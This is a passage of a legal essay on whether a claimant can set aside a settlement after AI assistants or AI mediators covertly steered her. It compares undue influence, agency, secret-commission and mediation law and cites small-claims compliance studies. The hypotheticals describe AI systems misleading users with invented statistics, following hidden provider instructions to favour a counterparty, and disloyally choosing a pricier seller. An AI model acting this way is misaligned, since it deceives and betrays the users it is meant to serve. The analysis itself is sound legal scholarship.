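A low price is weak evidence of steering in any case. Suppose AI systems have steered 5% of claimants like Mara, and 60% of those claimants settle for under $50,000, compared with 20% of the others. Among 1,000 claimants, 30 who were steered and 190 who were not will settle that low, so fewer than one in seven low settlements involves steering. That small proportion alone might not rule out a duty, as Lord Nicholls presumed that husbands wronged only a small minority of the wives who signed guarantees. But a defendant that had to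 worry about every favourable price would find it hard to settle anything.

Other facts give Delta more warning. Mara might write to Delta that she is settling because only 40% of such claims succeed, when Delta's own records show 60%. English law may let Delta keep quiet about her mistake, as the shipping case *Statoil* showed. Under section 164(2), however, the message could give Delta reason to know that someone had misinformed her. The mediator's provider could also give Delta reason to know this if it advertises to companies that it will "bring claimants' expectations down".

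The best simple trigger would be a financial link between one party and the company whose AI advises the other. Delta would know about such a link without examining Mara's state of mind, just as a bank knows that a guarantor is married to the borrower. The law could then require Delta to tell her about the link and suggest a second opinion from someone with no such link. That opinion should not come from another product of the same provider. The Lords allowed one solicitor to act for both spouses because, in advising the wife, a solicitor takes on professional duties to her alone, but an AI provider that serves both sides may owe no comparable duty to either.

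### Who answers for what an AI does?

All these rules depend on knowing who exerted the influence. That is usually clear when a company's own system speaks to a customer. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt. It ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88, roughly the discount he had missed, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and nobody asked the tribunal to cancel a contract.

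Companies still sometimes try to disown offers their systems make. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a BMW dealer's chatbot offered Zack Giacomelli enough for his car to pay off his loan, and the dealer soon called to withdraw the offer. A dealer may normally withdraw an offer that the customer has not accepted, whether a person or a chatbot made it. After acceptance, the dealer would need a legal ground, such as a mistake so obvious that the customer must have noticed it.

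Legislation supports the same conclusion. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The section covers whether a contract exists and leaves its terms to the ordinary law. It does not address whether a party can cancel the contract because a system misled them.

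The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which a United Nations body drafted for countries to enact if they wish, goes further. It attributes a system's actions as the parties have agreed or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system for the purpose in question. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known this. Delta could not hold Mara to an offer from her system to settle for $48, but nobody would mistake an offer of $48,000 for a malfunction.

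Attributing an assistant's actions to its user creates a problem for Mara. If her assistant has authority to accept offers, its acceptance counts as hers, even if its provider was secretly serving Delta. That establishes that she has a contract with Delta, but not that she consented to being steered. The two issues need separate answers, just as a human agent can bind a client to a deal while betraying the client in making it. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting By Agent* (2026) predicts that courts will apply familiar doctrine and ask whether the user's earlier delegation, together with what the system later did, amounted to assent. That question gets harder to answer the more choice the user left to the system.

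The software itself is not a person in law, and treating it as the "third person" in article 3.2.8 would achieve little. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties for disloyalty, but software cannot. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead uses it as a list of harms that engineers should prevent.

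So the third person has to be the provider. The provider fits that role well when its staff wrote the secret instructions, because they then committed the deception through the software. It also fits, though less easily, when the system invents a statistic that nobody intended, because a court could follow the reasoning in *Moffatt* and treat the statements its service makes to Mara as the provider's own.

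Delta might also be responsible for what a shared mediator does because Delta helped to appoint it, but *Etridge* suggests otherwise. The banks in that case had asked for the wives to receive legal advice, and often arranged it to protect themselves, but the House of Lords held that this did not make the solicitors the banks' agents. The banks did not control the advice or know what the solicitors told the wives. That reasoning does not protect Delta if it can see or change how the mediator talks to Mara.

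### Disloyal advisers and hidden commissions

Mara's own assistant is different because its provider has a deal with Delta, so Delta can hardly claim to be innocent. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item at an acceptable price and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

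A human agent who did this would breach the *duty of loyalty*, which requires an agent to act for the client's benefit in everything connected with the task. The client loses $25, and it is no defence that $450 was within the limit. Mara's settlement has the same structure. Doctrines that require a shocking price are hard to apply to such a case, but a duty of loyalty still applies because it concerns whom the adviser served.

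Companies that deploy language models routinely add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation. Riedl and Desai cite the 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above the user's. A provider could therefore use a system prompt to tell an assistant to favour certain sellers, and the assistant would follow that instruction over the user's wish for the lowest price unless another rule prevented this.

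Under article 2.2.7 of the UNIDROIT principles (2016), a client can cancel a contract that her agent concluded while in a conflict of interests if the other party knew or ought to have known of the conflict. She loses that right if she consented to the conflict, knew or ought to have known of it herself, or failed to object within a reasonable time after the agent disclosed it. She does not have to prove a false statement or a bad price, and reliance does not protect the other party.

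This would help Mara if her assistant had accepted the offer for her. But the article covers contracts "concluded by an agent", and her assistant only advised her and left her to sign. A court could extend the article beyond its wording to cover advisers, whose disloyalty does the same damage. The agent would also have to be the provider, because software cannot be an agent for the same reason it cannot be a third person.

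English law covers similar cases under its rules on secret commissions. If Delta pays someone who owes Mara a fiduciary duty, and she has not given informed consent, the payment is a bribe in civil law even if nobody would call it corrupt. She can recover it and may be able to cancel the contract. She does not have to prove that the payment changed the agent's advice, which avoids the problem of showing that steering caused a particular decision.

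*Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (UK Supreme Court, 2025) limits these rules considerably. Three customers bought cars on credit from dealers who arranged the loans and took commission from the lenders. The customers either did not know about the commission or did not properly understand it. The Court of Appeal found for all three customers, but the Supreme Court held that the payments were not bribes because the dealers owed the customers no fiduciary duty. A dealer sells cars for its own profit. Helping a customer find a loan does not amount to a promise of undivided loyalty, and the customer's trust alone cannot create a fiduciary duty.

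One of the three, Marcus Johnson, still won under consumer credit legislation that lets courts correct unfair lending relationships. His dealer's commission was a quarter of the amount he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork hid that the dealer had to offer Johnson's business to this lender first. The court ordered the lender to pay him the commission of £1,650.95, with interest. Mara could not use that legislation because a settlement is not a loan.

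Her case therefore depends on what the provider undertook. A shopping site with a chat window is much like the car dealer, and customers should expect it to try to sell them things. An assistant offered as "your advocate in any dispute" has nothing to sell Mara except advice, so an undertaking of loyalty is far easier to infer. Providers may respond by promising less. A provider that states plainly that it takes money from companies such as Delta and does not act only for the user probably avoids the duty, though it may lose some customers. The trust that was insufficient for a fiduciary duty in *Hopcraft* may still be enough for undue influence, which depends on the relationship that actually developed.

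### The four sources compared

The table assumes that Mara settled because of the false 40% figure and cancels promptly after finding out. "Relied" means that Delta has paid her or taken some other material step because of the settlement.

| Who steered Mara | Delta has not yet relied | Delta has relied |
|---|---|---|
| A. Delta's own AI | She can cancel under all three systems | The same |
| B. Her assistant, whose provider has a deal with Delta | She can cancel under all three, if the deal gave Delta reason to know | The same |
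| C. Shared mediator with secret instructions | Restatement and UNIDROIT: she can cancel. English law: bound | Bound, unless UNIDROIT's rule treats the provider as acting for Delta |
| D. Shared mediator with a tendency from training | Restatement: she can probably cancel. UNIDROIT: perhaps, for mistake. English law: bound | Bound, except perhaps if both sides believed the figure |

Delta's reliance does not matter in the first two rows, because Delta loses protection through its own conduct or knowledge. In the third row, reliance decides the outcome everywhere except England. The fourth row is less certain, because article 3.2.8(2) covers an outsider's fraud, threats and exploitation but not innocent errors. Mara would have to use the general rule on mistake in article 3.2.2, which also allows cancellation if the other side has not yet relied on the agreement. Delta would again reply that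 she accepted the risk of a mistake by settling.

If the mediator used real but selected cases, the influenced party's chances are lower in every row of the table, because she must first show that the selection misled her. If the influence consisted only of timing and framing, she must prove undue influence, which she can realistically do only if the intermediary was her own assistant or a mediator with secret instructions.

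### Changing the price or suing the provider

Cancellation is a crude remedy for a settlement that was merely too low. If a court could raise the price to $60,000, Mara would get an even split and Delta would still be $15,000 better off than with an average trial. Adaptation for gross disparity is unavailable because the price is not shocking. The UNIDROIT principles' separate form of adaptation for mistakes does not help either. It would let Delta save the contract by performing it as Mara had understood it, but she understood the settlement correctly and was wrong only about the claim she gave up. The commentary also excludes this form in cases of fraud and threats, where it would be too much to expect the parties to preserve the contract.

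In *O'Brien* the wife remained liable for the £60,000 she had meant to risk, which looks like adaptation. English courts have not generally done this. In *TSB Bank v Camfield* (1995), the Court of Appeal released a wife from the whole mortgage, even though she had believed that her liability was limited to £15,000.

Damages leave the settlement in place. Under article 3.2.16 of the UNIDROIT principles, Mara can claim them from Delta if Delta knew or ought to have known of the ground for cancelling, whether or not she cancels. The aim is to put her where she would have been without the contract. If the alternative was a trial worth $45,000, she has lost nothing, because she already has $48,000. She has to show that refusing would probably have brought a better offer. If there was a 70% chance that Delta would have agreed to $60,000, and a 30% chance of a trial, refusing was worth

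0.7 × $60,000 + 0.3 × $45,000 = $55,500,

and her loss is $7,500. A court might require proof that the better offer was more likely than not, and then award the full $12,000 or nothing.

If Delta is innocent, it owes Mara no damages, so she would turn to the provider. This is the fairest result when the shared mediator had secret instructions, because the wrongdoer pays and Delta keeps a settlement it made in good faith. Under *Etridge*, a badly advised wife had much the same remedy, a claim against her solicitor. Mara could sue for deceit if the provider's staff meant to mislead her, for negligent misstatement if they were careless, or for breach of whatever the provider promised her. If the provider owed her a fiduciary duty, she could also claim any secret payment it received, without proving a loss.

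Such claims are still largely untried. Riedl and Desai describe the liability of companies that train or deploy a disloyal agent as unresolved. The provider's terms of use will probably limit what it owes, though those limits are weakest against fraud claims. Product liability laws are little help because they mostly cover injury and property damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software but not purely financial losses like Mara's.

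### When nobody meant to steer her

The hardest case is the mediator whose training biased it toward quick settlements, because most of these rules depend on someone having acted wrongly. If the system invented the 40% figure, Mara can at least point to a false statement and ask a court to attribute it to the provider. But if it only chose when to speak and how to phrase things, there is no false statement to attribute and no person who persuaded her unfairly.

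It may be unclear which side lost. A mediator that favours speed will press whichever side seems most willing to give way, which could be Mara in one dispute and the company in the next. The mediator may also have given both sides the same false figure. In that case Delta was mistaken too, and American law and the UNIDROIT principles both allow cancellation for a serious shared mistake, in some cases even after a party has relied on the agreement. The risk Mara took by settling would still count against her.

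American law sometimes releases a person from a contract even though nobody wronged them. In *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (New York, 1969), reprinted by H2O, a 60-year-old teacher on leave for mental illness chose the largest possible pension, which left nothing for her husband, and died within two months. She had understood the choice, but her psychiatrist testified that she was unable to make decisions. The court ordered a new trial, holding that such a person may be released from the contract if the other side knew of the illness or was on notice of it. It noted that the retirement system would suffer little harm.

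Mara is not ill, and a court is unlikely to find that she lacked capacity because she spent an evening with a persuasive mediator. Even if it did, she would still have to show that Delta had reason to know, and the mediator's tendency can't be detected from a single negotiation. Only the provider could find it, by comparing thousands of negotiations. If its mediator handles 10,000 disputes and costs one side an average of $1,500 in each, the total is $15 million, but no single loss is worth a lawsuit. Mara's best claim is that the provider was careless not to test for this. If it tested properly and found nothing, she probably has no claim against anyone.

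## Setting aside a mediated settlement

When a shared mediator steers one party, general contract law often protects the other party because it did nothing wrong. But mediators have their own duties, and a party can sometimes have a settlement set aside because the mediator breached those duties, even if the other party is innocent.

### What a mediator owes the parties

The main American code, the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (2005), requires a mediator to leave the decision to the parties, be impartial, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose any that exist. A conflict can come from any past or present relationship with a participant that reasonably raises a question about the mediator's impartiality. An AI provider that sells other services to Delta has such a relationship.

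A mediator must also be more truthful than a negotiator. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), on lawyers who act as mediators, explains why. A lawyer bargaining for Delta may understate what Delta would pay, because negotiators expect this of each other and discount it. Mara has no reason to be on her guard with someone who has told her he is neutral. A lawyer-mediator therefore may not tell her that an offer is the best she will get if he knows that it isn't, and he must be careful not to mislead her about the strength of her case. He may pass on one of Delta's bluffs, but not in a way that suggests he believes it.

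The mediator can still influence Mara. He may give her truthful information that makes the right choice obvious, and may predict how a court would rule. He may not add that settling is therefore in her best interest, because she might think he was protecting her as her own lawyer would. Other rules are stricter. Florida's, as quoted in the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine* (2001), prohibited mediators from giving any opinion on how the court would resolve the case. A mediator who honestly told Mara she had a 60% chance of winning would have complied with the American Bar Association's opinion but broken Florida's rule.

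### Persuasion as part of the job

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Mediators cannot impose an outcome, so much of their job is winning people's trust and persuading them. Thirteen described caucuses, private meetings in which they ask each side questions that would embarrass it in front of the other. Eleven described checking whether a party's expectations were realistic as the talks closed, and six made recommendations. One recalled persuading a husband who "wanted the wife on the street" to accept a fair agreement. Sophie, a divorce mediator, thought that pushing people towards agreement at all was overstepping.

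Some accepted mediation methods can look improper when described. Noah, a senior business mediator, dealt with a combative lawyer by concentrating on the client's chief executive and finance director and keeping the lawyer in the background. In *Odorizzi*, the absence of advisers was a sign of undue influence. Two executives with their lawyer in the room are in a much stronger position than the sleepless schoolteacher in that case. The comparison suggests that a court cannot recognise misconduct from the technique alone and must also ask how it affected the party's ability to refuse.

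The mediators disagreed about using software to persuade parties. Sophie felt unable to tell people that they were overestimating their chances, but thought an AI system could do it by giving them a probability. Another mediator, Lina, had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure, which anchored the negotiation and stalled it. Her experience is a reason to be wary of Sophie's idea.

### The Valchines' mediation

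Kalliope and David Valchine's divorce had been going on for up to two years when a Florida court sent them to mediation in August 1999. Both brought lawyers, and she also brought her brother. The mediator put the two sides in separate rooms and went back and forth for seven or eight hours, until they signed a 23-page agreement. One provision let the husband dispose of embryos that the couple had frozen during fertility treatment. She wanted to keep them but had "reluctantly agreed". A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside.

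She testified that the mediator told her the judge would never give her the embryos, threatened to report that the talks failed because of her, and assured her that she could sign now and still object to individual terms at the final hearing. He also told her that she had no right to her husband's federal pensions, that they were worth only about $200 a month, and that fighting for them would cost at least $70,000. At $200 a month, the pensions would have taken more than 29 years to cover that cost, but just over six years to cover $15,000. She testified that she would have gone to trial if he had given her the lower figure. Towards the end, she said, he gave everyone five minutes to finish because his daughter was leaving for law school.

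Neither the husband nor his lawyer had coerced the wife, and they knew of no misconduct by the mediator. Under Florida's general rule, the settlement would therefore stand, because an outsider's duress does not invalidate a contract between two other people. For that reason, the official who first heard the case had made no findings about the mediator. The mediator had testified before the wife did, so nobody had confronted him with her account.

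The appeal court kept the general rule but made an exception for court-ordered mediation. It reasoned that such a mediator is in effect an agent of the court, "no ordinary third party," and must follow the procedures that the court system prescribes. If he substantially departs from them, neither side can rightfully claim the benefit of the resulting agreement. Courts also have an inherent power to protect their processes from abuse, and the judges thought it would be unconscionable to enforce an agreement that a court's own mediator had obtained by coercion.

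The husband's innocence therefore did not decide the case. He might lose a bargain he had made honestly, because he had made it in a court process and was entitled to its benefits only if that process was properly run. The appeal court did not find that the wife's account was true, but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the mediator had substantially violated the rules and whether that had led to the settlement.

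Courts elsewhere have not all followed this approach. Tetunic (2018), in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker*, notes that serious allegations of mediator misconduct have produced different results. Even in Florida, the exception would not help Mara if she and Delta had chosen their AI mediator themselves. It might help if a court had sent them to that mediator, which is plausible for small claims. Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2024) describes an online tool that Colorado's courts were developing for such cases, which would let the parties negotiate with a mediator's help without visiting a courthouse. If a court replaced that mediator with an AI system and ordered people to use it, the court could hardly deny responsibility for the system's conduct.

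### A settlement already being paid

*McClain v. Warren*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, is closer to the usual result. Billy McClain sued his employer, Athens State University, for race discrimination and retaliation. On 7 August 2024, at the end of a mediation, he signed a sheet of settlement terms, and nine days later the university began paying him. His lawyer asked for two minor changes to the full release, and the university accepted them. But McClain never signed the release, and in December he said he no longer wanted to settle. He was still accepting the payments when the university asked the court to enforce the deal.

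He testified that he had never been in a mediation before, that it had exhausted him, and that the mediator and his own lawyer had both pressured him. He had wanted to take his chances in court, but "everyone was against that decision". A magistrate judge then had to decide whether the mediator and the lawyer should testify about this at an upcoming hearing.

In an order of 3 March 2025, the judge ruled that neither should, because nothing they could add would help McClain. He applied the Restatement's rule on undue influence by an outsider, which protected the university because it had been paying for months and there was no sign that it knew of any improper pressure. The claim of duress by an outsider failed for the same reason. The claim of duress by the university failed because McClain could reasonably have continued his lawsuit instead of settling. The judge left McClain's other objections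 for the hearing, including his argument that he had withdrawn before the university's trustees approved the deal. The order cites *Vitakis-Valchine* for the general rule that protects an innocent counterparty, not for the exception.

It also lists about a dozen cases in which courts rejected complaints about a mediator's conduct. In one, a mediator had warned a woman that if she pursued her claim she would be stuck in a room "filled with white men" questioning every aspect of her life. In another, *Chitkara v. New York Telephone* (2002), a federal appeals court held that someone whose lawyer is present cannot rely on a mediator's prediction of a claim's value if it is based on a fact that is easy to check. Mara could argue that her case is different, because she had no lawyer with her and could not easily check the success rate of similar claims.

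Timing is harder for her to overcome. The judge contrasted McClain with the plaintiff in an earlier Alabama case, *Stoudmire v. U.S. Xpress* (2013), who had not yet accepted any payment and so could still rely on undue influence by an outsider. A party who suspects the mediator therefore has reason not to cash the cheque, but a victim of covert influence suspects nothing and will normally cash it.

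### Settlements that cross borders

The Singapore Convention on Mediation lets a party to an international commercial settlement enforce it in the courts of member countries, or rely on it there to show that the dispute is over. The convention grew out of work that UNCITRAL, the UN trade law body, agreed to in 2014, according to Verbist (2019), who attended the drafting sessions. It excludes consumer, family, inheritance and employment disputes, so it would matter to Mara only if she were, for example, a supplier with a claim against Delta and Delta were based in another country.

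Article 5(1) lists the grounds on which a court may refuse to help the party relying on the settlement. Two of them concern the mediator:

- **Paragraph (e)** applies if the mediator seriously breached the standards that govern mediators or the mediation, and the party would not have settled without the breach.
- **Paragraph (f)** applies if the mediator failed to disclose circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about his impartiality or independence. The failure must have had a material impact or undue influence on the party, who would not have settled without it.

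Neither paragraph's test depends on what the counterparty knew or whether it has already paid. Mara could therefore resist the settlement in cases where she would be bound under the Restatement. But the remedy is narrower than cancellation. The court may refuse to give the settlement effect under the convention, but does not have to, and the contract survives unless some national law undoes it. Under both paragraphs, Mara must also prove that she would have refused $48,000.

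The standards in paragraph (e) could come from legislation, a professional code or the parties' own agreement. Guidance on AI is still voluntary. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) make their suggested uses of AI subject to safeguards. According to Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026), these include party autonomy, confidentiality and neutrality. Under the Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026), mediators should be open about using generative AI and treat its output as something to explore, not as a conclusion. A breach of such guidance would count more readily if the parties had written the guidance into their mediation agreement.

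### How confidentiality hides the proof

People speak more freely in mediation if nobody can repeat their words in court, but the same protection can conceal what a mediator said to them.

About a dozen American states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act (2001), which lets a party keep mediation communications out of evidence and stop others from disclosing them. Delta could therefore try to prevent Mara from telling a court what the mediator told her. The act makes an exception for claims to cancel a mediated contract. To use it, Mara must show a judge, in a private hearing, that she cannot get the evidence any other way and that the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. Even then she cannot compel the mediator to testify, so in a dispute about a caucus, her own testimony may be the only evidence of what happened.

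California is stricter. *Truth, Confidentiality and the Case for Mediation*, from the mediation provider JAMS, calls the state's protection of mediation confidentiality "near-absolute" and credits it with making candour possible. *Cassel v. Superior Court* (California Supreme Court, 2011) shows the drawback. Michael Cassel settled a business dispute for $1.25 million after 14 hours of mediation, then sued his own lawyers. He alleged that they had a conflict of interest and had pushed him to take less than the case was worth, threatening to abandon him just before trial and following him to the bathroom to keep arguing.

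The court held that he could not use his private conversations with his lawyers about the mediation, even though neither the mediator nor the other side took part in them. California's statute covers anything said for the purpose of a mediation and makes no exception for malpractice claims. The judges declined to add one and left that to the legislature, which later required lawyers to warn their clients about the rule in writing before a mediation.

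*Cassel* could hurt Mara even if the disloyal system was her own assistant. If she consulted it during a mediation and later sued its provider, the provider could argue that the whole chat was "for the purpose of" the mediation and keep it out of evidence.

### Is an AI system a mediator?

These protections depend on definitions that legislators wrote with people in mind. The Uniform Mediation Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". Under a literal reading, a session that an AI system conducts alone is not a mediation, and its logs have no special protection. Without that protection, Mara could more easily prove her case against Delta, but her other opponents could also demand the logs, in which she may have described her debts and her fear of testifying. If a human supervises the session, as can happen with Adri, a court might treat that person as the mediator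 and the logs as protected.

California defines a mediator as a "neutral person", and the state's Evidence Code counts companies as persons, so a provider could qualify. Mara could reply that a provider with secret instructions to favour low settlements is not neutral, so no protected mediation took place. A court might hesitate to accept this, because she would have to prove it with the evidence whose confidentiality is in dispute.

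The Singapore Convention defines mediation as involving help from "a third person or persons" who cannot impose a solution, but it does not explicitly require that person to be human. To rely on the convention, Delta would have to argue that the provider is such a person, which would make it hard for Delta to deny that the provider had a mediator's duties.

Even where the protection applies, evidence that was available anyway does not become secret because someone used it in the mediation. Mara should therefore still be able to obtain the provider's contracts with Delta, its sales material and its test results. It is less clear whether she can obtain the system's standing instructions, since the provider wrote them for use in mediations, but it did so before her dispute began and did not address them to either party. These documents are probably more useful than the chat for proving hidden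 instructions.

### Secret instructions and an unintended tendency

Mara's complaint that the mediator had secret instructions fits the mediation rules well. If the convention applies, the provider's silence about those instructions clearly falls within paragraph (f). Under the Uniform Mediation Act, a mediator who hides a known conflict also loses the right to claim confidentiality, although Delta keeps its own. In an ordinary American case, however, *McClain* suggests that once Delta has paid in good faith, the settlement stands and Mara should pursue the provider. That order quotes a mediation treatise's point that it is difficult to prove a mediator gains an unfair advantage when people settle. Mara could at least answer that a provider hoping for more of Delta's business has an obvious advantage to gain.

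Rules against misrepresentation are harder to apply to the AI mediator whose training favours quick settlement. Florida's rule covered only intentional or knowing falsehoods, and the American Bar Association prohibits statements that the mediator knows to be false. If the system has just invented a figure, nobody knows that it is false. Florida's separate ban on improper influence was not worded to require intent or knowledge, and a mediator can be partial without realising it.

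A preference for speed may not amount to partiality. The Valchines' mediator allegedly wanted to get home to his daughter, and that put pressure on both spouses. The preference becomes partial if haste regularly disadvantages one kind of party more than the other, such as claimants who are short of money. Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an AI agent in mediation has to put somebody's priorities first, whether the parties', the mediator's, the host institution's or the paying client's. A provider that markets its service on how many cases it closes has made that choice, even if it never instructed the system about Mara.

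### When a draft becomes intervention

In February 2026, UNCITRAL held a panel in New York on AI and remote mediation. According to its *Colloquium on the use of artificial intelligence in dispute resolution* (2026), the panel would examine how to ensure that AI supports human judgment and trust instead of replacing them. In *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin, one of the speakers, put to the panel three questions that he thought the evidence could not resolve.

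The first question was whether it is preparation or intervention when an AI system generates a settlement structure and the mediator presents it without material changes. Suppose a human mediator asks a system for a proposal, gets one for $48,000 and forwards it to both sides. Mara will take it as a neutral person's considered view, and it will anchor her whoever wrote it. It is sensible to call this intervention once a party sees the proposal, and to hold the mediator responsible for it. By contrast, MAIA, a tool used by the Singapore International Mediation Centre, is mostly used for preparation. It builds chronologies, compares the parties' positions and drafts initial agreements for their lawyers to revise, but it takes no part in the sessions.

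McLaughlin's second question was whether access to AI creates a new imbalance of power. Telling Mara that Delta uses a negotiating system does not give her an equally good one. He asked whether to give the parties equal access, restrict AI, or leave the matter to the market.

UNCITRAL is not close to answering these questions with a new treaty. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), written by observers at the commission's session that summer, reports that the commission decided to continue researching AI in mediation. The only related drafting it started was guidance for remote hearings and remote mediation.

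The third question was whether AI mediation is still mediation. McLaughlin pointed out that no study had compared an AI system with a trained professional mediator on any task, because the human comparison groups were all untrained volunteers or law students. He added that if people keep to a mediated agreement partly because somebody genuinely listened to them, settlement rates alone cannot show whether AI mediation works.

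## How long mediated settlements last, and what consent has to do with it

A settlement is *durable* if the parties perform it and nobody reopens it. A common explanation for why people keep to mediated agreements is that they chose them. If that is right, a settlement produced by covert influence should tend not to last, because the influenced party did not really choose it. People may also reason backwards, from the fact that a settlement has lasted to the conclusion that both sides must have freely accepted it. Delta would almost certainly argue this if Mara complained two years later.

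### Payment in Maine and Boston

Much of the evidence comes from small claims courts. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, drew 403 cases from six courts in Maine, which then heard claims of up to $800. Mediation usually took 20 to 40 minutes, with both sides in the same room. If the parties agreed, the mediator wrote down the terms, and a judge almost always approved them as the court's judgment, which gave them the same legal force as a judge's decision. The researchers interviewed the parties four to eight weeks after the case, and telephoned again after six to eighteen months if the defendant had not yet paid in full. They analysed the 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing something, nearly always money.

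Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, interviewed 281 people from 221 cases in four courts around Boston, six to twelve weeks after their court dates. The table shows the share of defendants who paid. The Maine figures come from the later interviews.

| How the case ended | Maine: paid in full | Maine: paid nothing | Boston: paid in full | Boston: paid nothing |
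|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 80.7% | 7.0% | 62% | 18% |
| Agreement negotiated without a mediator | 48.3% | 13.8% | not studied | not studied |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 61.1% | 25.0% | 71% | 21% |
| Judgment without mediation | 44.5% | 35.0% | 60% | 31% |

Defendants in Maine were nearly twice as likely to pay a mediated agreement in full as a judgment. Around Boston, the rates of full payment were almost the same. Fewer defendants there paid nothing after mediation than after a judgment, but the overall difference in payment could be due to chance. The Boston interviews took place earlier, but this does not explain the contrast, because Maine's gap was already present at its first interviews. By then, 72.8% of defendants with mediated agreements had paid in full, compared with 35.0% of those with judgments.

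Neither group of courts assigned cases to mediation at random, so the people who mediated may have been more likely to pay anyway. McEwen and Maiman could partly check this because judges often sent people to mediation without asking them. Among defendants who reached a mediated agreement, 82.2% of those who felt they had chosen mediation paid in full, compared with 78.0% of those who felt they had no choice. Willingness to mediate apparently made little difference to whether they paid.

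But settling is voluntary, and defendants who intend to pay may be more willing to agree. One way to account for this is to count everyone who tried mediation, whether or not they settled. In Maine, 76% of the 150 defendants who tried mediation paid in full, compared with 44.5% of those who went straight to a judge. In Boston, the figures were 66% and 60%. The difference in Maine remains, but this check is imperfect because both counts leave out defendants who ended up owing nothing.

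Neil Vidmar, who studied a court in Ontario, suspected another kind of selection. If a plaintiff claims $750 from someone who already admits owing $500, the defendant has a reason to compromise and may well pay most of the money however the case ends. A reply to Vidmar, *The relative significance of disputing forum and dispute characteristics*, accepts that such features matter but concludes that whether a case is mediated or tried predicts payment better. Wissler's data support the reply on one point. Defendants who admitted part of the debt were more common in mediation than in cases that had only a trial, but their admission did not predict whether they paid.

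The reason Boston differed so much from Maine is still unclear. Wissler interviewed at most 36% of the people approached whose cases went to trial without mediation, compared with 60% of those who settled in mediation, and defendants who had paid may have been more willing to talk. But people whose mediation had failed were about as willing to be interviewed as those who settled, and they had the best payment record. Other studies have found compliance with mediated agreements ranging from 59% to 93%, so courts have no single compliance rate to rely on.

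### How much of this is consent?

McEwen and Maiman attribute the Maine result largely to consent. Unlike someone under a judge's order, a party to an agreement knows it could have refused. Having agreed, the party feels responsible for the outcome, wants to act consistently with it and would be embarrassed to back out. McEwen and Maiman write that agreement adds "guarantees of personal honor to the formal guarantees of law".

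They count consent as real even when a weaker party gives in to an unfair settlement under pressure, so long as refusing was possible. One plaintiff who had accepted a settlement and later called it unfair said, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it." Something very similar happens to Mara when the intermediary holds back an offer until the end of a long evening.

Part of the difference in payment came from the terms. Mediated agreements averaged 55% of the original claim, while judgments averaged 80%, and people are more likely to pay a smaller debt. Agreements also included a payment plan or immediate payment much more often than judgments did, and a defendant who paid on the spot had already complied. In 14 cases the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool, and all 14 defendants complied in full. When McEwen and Maiman allowed for these and other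 differences, settling by agreement still raised the chance that a defendant paid something by about 11 percentage points, but it had no clear effect on whether those who paid something paid in full.

Agreements reached without a mediator fit the consent explanation poorly. Those defendants had consented just as much, yet only 48.3% paid in full, close to the rate for judgments. Few paid nothing, so consent may get people to start paying without getting them to finish. There were only 29 unmediated agreements, too few to be confident about. More data would be useful, because most disputes that end in agreement never reach a mediator. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports that formal mediation and arbitration conclude only about 1.6% of justice problems worldwide, and that negotiated agreement is by far the most common way to resolve them.

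Most of the Maine defendants who had agreed to a settlement they thought unfair still paid it in full (75%, compared with 83% of those who thought theirs fair). Wissler found no significant relationship between payment and how fair or satisfying defendants thought the outcome was.

### Returns to court in Maryland

Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, in *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, measured durability differently. They checked court records to see whether anyone had returned within 12 months for an enforcement action, which included appeals and motions to reopen the case as well as seizing wages to pay a debt. ADR (alternative dispute resolution) here meant a session on the day of trial with a volunteer, usually a mediator.

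After adjusting for differences between the cases, they estimated that 21% of those settled in such a session would return to court, compared with 42% of all the others. The Maryland Judiciary's *Impact of ADR on responsibility, empowerment, and resolution* compares the same 21% with 46% for cases that ended in a verdict.

Resolution Systems Institute's *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution* took its comparison cases from days when no mediator was in court, so the offers of mediation were not quite random, though the paper describes them that way. This is a sensible substitute for random assignment, since people rarely get to choose their trial date by whether a mediator will be there. But everyone in the mediation group had agreed to mediate, and some people in the comparison group would presumably have refused.

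A larger problem with the 21% is that it covers only people who settled, and random offers would not have fixed that. Some of the others had tried mediation but were too far apart to agree. Charkoudian and colleagues could not establish whether a failed session made a return to court more or less likely. They also could not show that people who settled without help returned less often than everyone else, although they had only 15 such cases.

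### What the mediator does

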